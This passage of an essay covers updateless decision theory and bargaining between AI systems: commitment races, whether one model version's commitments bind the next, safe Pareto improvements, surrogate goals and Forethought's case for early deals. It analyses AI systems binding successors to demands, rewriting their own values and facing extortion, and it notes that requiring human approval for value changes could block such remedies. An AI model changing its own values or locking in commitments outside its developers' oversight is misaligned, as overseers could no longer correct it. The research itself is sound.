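They also proved a version for Dai's original design, which picks one action at a time. This version needs a further assumption, because such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent must press a red or green button twice, with no memory of the first press, and earns $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is a 0.8 probability that its other press is red, pressing red has an expected value of $4 and pressing green $2. It would then have a reason to rewrite itself as an agent that plans both presses together.

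These theorems weaken the case of the critic's opponents less than they might seem to. They use a fixed prior for all expectations, so they apply equally to an agent with a terrible prior. The self-modifications they cover replace particular responses with others. An agent with limited knowledge might instead want to adopt whatever prior a better-informed agent would choose, without knowing what that prior is. Demski made a similar point in the dialogue, that Alice can trust Bob's beliefs over her own before she learns what his are.

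### Yudkowsky and Soto on realistic priors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose early writing on decision theory prompted Dai's, rejects the idea that updateless agents must choose between learning and commitment. In a reply to Soto, he says such an agent never needs to avoid information. He says learning just means responding to news as one's past self would have wanted.

Soto accepts this description but thinks the problem remains, because the past self may have wanted the wrong thing. One of Alice's two priors for her ten drivers led her to learn from the first crash, and the other led her to keep crashing. With either prior, she responds to news exactly as her past self would have wanted.

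Soto and Yudkowsky disagree about how good the priors of real AI systems will be. According to Soto, Yudkowsky thinks superintelligent systems will very likely start from priors good enough to avoid commitment races. Soto puts the chance that most of them will coordinate easily below 50 percent. Soto argues that greater intelligence makes it easier to beat a human at Go but not to beat a copy of oneself, and that bargaining is more like playing against the copy. Smarter agents find better ways to cooperate, but they also find better ways to get a little more than their share.

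Soto also compares updateless agents to gamblers who stake everything on a favourable bet and eventually go broke. Soto admits that the comparison isn't decisive, because agents that update may lose their resources to opponents who exploit them.

A pretrained prior contains knowledge of bargaining, which gives Yudkowsky's side some support, but that knowledge doesn't ensure that Alice's estimate falls on the right side of one third. Soto's argument also applies especially to language models, because their opponents may be other models of similar ability.

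### Should one version's commitments bind the next?

Developers regularly replace their models with ones trained on newer text. If an agent takes its prior from the base model, each replacement brings a new prior, even if the agent's decision theory doesn't allow its prior to change. Suppose version 1 assigns a probability of 0.25 to the other driver being stubborn and commits to daring, while version 2 assigns 0.4 and would rather swerve.

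In this case, version 2 can safely make its own choice, because each game of Chicken is over in moments and drivers who know which version they face can respond to its policy. A commitment needs to outlast a version only when someone relies on it before the replacement and it falls due afterwards. This can happen in counterfactual mugging. Version 1 agrees to pay on heads, the coin lands heads, and the result appears in version 2's training text. If version 2 uses its own base model as time zero, it refuses to pay. A predictor that foresees this refusal won't pay version 1 on tails, so version 1 gains nothing by agreeing.

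Making every commitment permanent would solve this problem but would also preserve version 1's mistakes. If 40 percent of drivers really are stubborn, daring earns 0.6 less per meeting than swerving, and every later version would keep losing that much.

Open-minded updatelessness suggests a compromise. Version 2 would work out what version 1 should have committed to, given a better understanding of the possibilities and of how to set priors, but without using how the coin landed. If developers discovered that their text mentioned stubborn drivers only half as often as normal ones, relative to how many of each there are, they could correct the 0.25 to 0.4 and release Alice from daring, but they would still owe the predictor $100.

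A single retraining run teaches the model new possibilities, corrects old errors and updates it on events since the original cutoff. To separate these changes, developers could archive version 1's base model and correct its known faults by hand, or use a better training method to build a new model from text that predates the original cutoff. *Coherent Care*, a later essay by Demski, considers a similar idea in theory. It calls the need to supply a prior "a real cost" of updateless decision theory, and suggests that an agent could keep its prior alongside its current beliefs, which would allow a form of open-mindedness.

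Either approach leaves the developers in control of the commitment. An opponent would have to trust them not to call an inconvenient outcome a flaw in the old prior. Opponents could also exploit retraining by staging a few well-publicised crashes before the developers collected the next version's training text.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach is to reduce the harm from bad commitments, so that a bad prior matters less. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the way agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. DiGiovanni's research plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk introduces the idea with an example of two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of some resource. Each can check the other's commitment only after a delay, so both may lock in their demands before they find out that these add up to 120 percent.

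One remedy is for both sides to agree beforehand to simulate a war if bargaining fails, and to accept the result. Suppose a real war would destroy 40 percent of the resource and give each side an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could expect 30 percent from fighting, but 50 percent from the simulation. Both can keep demanding 60 percent, and they don't have to agree on what is fair.

A surrogate goal is meant to draw threats away from an agent's original goal. The agent builds a successor that cares slightly more about the surrogate than about the original goal. If the successor minds losing a worthless statue a little more than losing a power station, an extortionist does better to threaten the statue. The original agent then loses nothing important if the extortionist carries out the threat.

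An agent might still refuse to take part, or demand more once it knows that conflict will do less harm. The parties might also favour different improvements and have to bargain over them. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) studied when agents that maximise expected utility would use such improvements. According to the summary in DiGiovanni's plan, under some conditions each agent prefers to take part, and none ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. If two agents each demanded 60 percent, for example, each would be sure of at least the equivalent of 40 percent.

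The conditions are demanding:

- The agents commit themselves independently of each other, so neither can gain by moving first.
- Neither expects those who refuse to take part to punish those who do.
- Each can verify how the other would have behaved if the commitments had been different.
- Each makes the same demand whether or not the other takes part, which the plan calls participation independence.

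Some researchers want a stricter version of the last condition. An agent might demand 60 percent from everyone, but only because it expects most of them to take part. If it would have demanded 50 percent from an opponent it knew would refuse to take part, the prospect of less damaging conflict has still raised its demand on that opponent.

The prior therefore matters less. The benefit of a simulated war doesn't depend on how common stubborn opponents are, but an agent's demand and its willingness to take part still depend on what it expects of others. Neural networks would also be difficult to verify, because opponents would need to know what a model would have done in situations that never arose. In the plan, DiGiovanni asks whether surrogate goals could avoid this problem, since an opponent might only have to check that the developers had changed the model's goal.

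Early decisions could rule these options out. For example, developers might, as a precaution, forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, but this would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal if nobody were left to approve one. The plan suggests that AI companies could include good material on safe Pareto improvements in their training data, which would make the pretraining distribution part of the remedy. DiGiovanni's informal impression is that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior & reasoning* is a guide for researchers who want to test models more systematically, and the work it describes is still at an early stage.

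### Deals that can't wait

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (Forethought, 2026) argues that some deals are possible only while both sides are uncertain. Parties who avoid relying on bad priors by putting off every important commitment until they know more would lose those deals. For example, an insurer will cover a house against a lightning strike only before the strike happens.

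In its main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive lead through AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both value resources logarithmically, so each doubling is worth the same to them. Each therefore values the gamble only as much as a guaranteed √(10,000 × 1) = 100 units, while an even split would guarantee each 5,000.

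This deal gradually breaks down as the two sides learn more. If the United States has a probability p of winning, its gamble is worth 10,000^p units. At p = 0.95 that is about 6,310, so it would reject an even split, although both sides would still prefer some less equal division to the gamble. Once it is certain who will win, the winner has no selfish reason to share anything. It is then in the position of an agent whose coin has landed heads, and an updateless winner would hand over the 5,000 units without being forced.

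Forethought's main worry about early deals is that people will make enormous decisions before they are wise enough. Its suggested safeguards include a cap on how much anyone can stake and a clause that lets a future AI model void a badly conceived deal. The model would have to distinguish a mistake that the parties could have recognised at the time from regret at losing. Open-minded updatelessness makes much the same distinction, because it lets an agent correct its prior but not update on the outcome.

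The safeguards could also apply to commitments that pass from one model version to the next. Two developers could let a neutral model decide whether an old commitment rested on a bad prior, so that neither judges its own case. They could also make commitments for a limited period and renegotiate when it ends, much as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years. Forethought warns that both sides may then race to strengthen their positions before the deadline. For language models, the deadline should be a fixed date. If it were the release of the next version, a developer could escape a losing bargain by retraining early.
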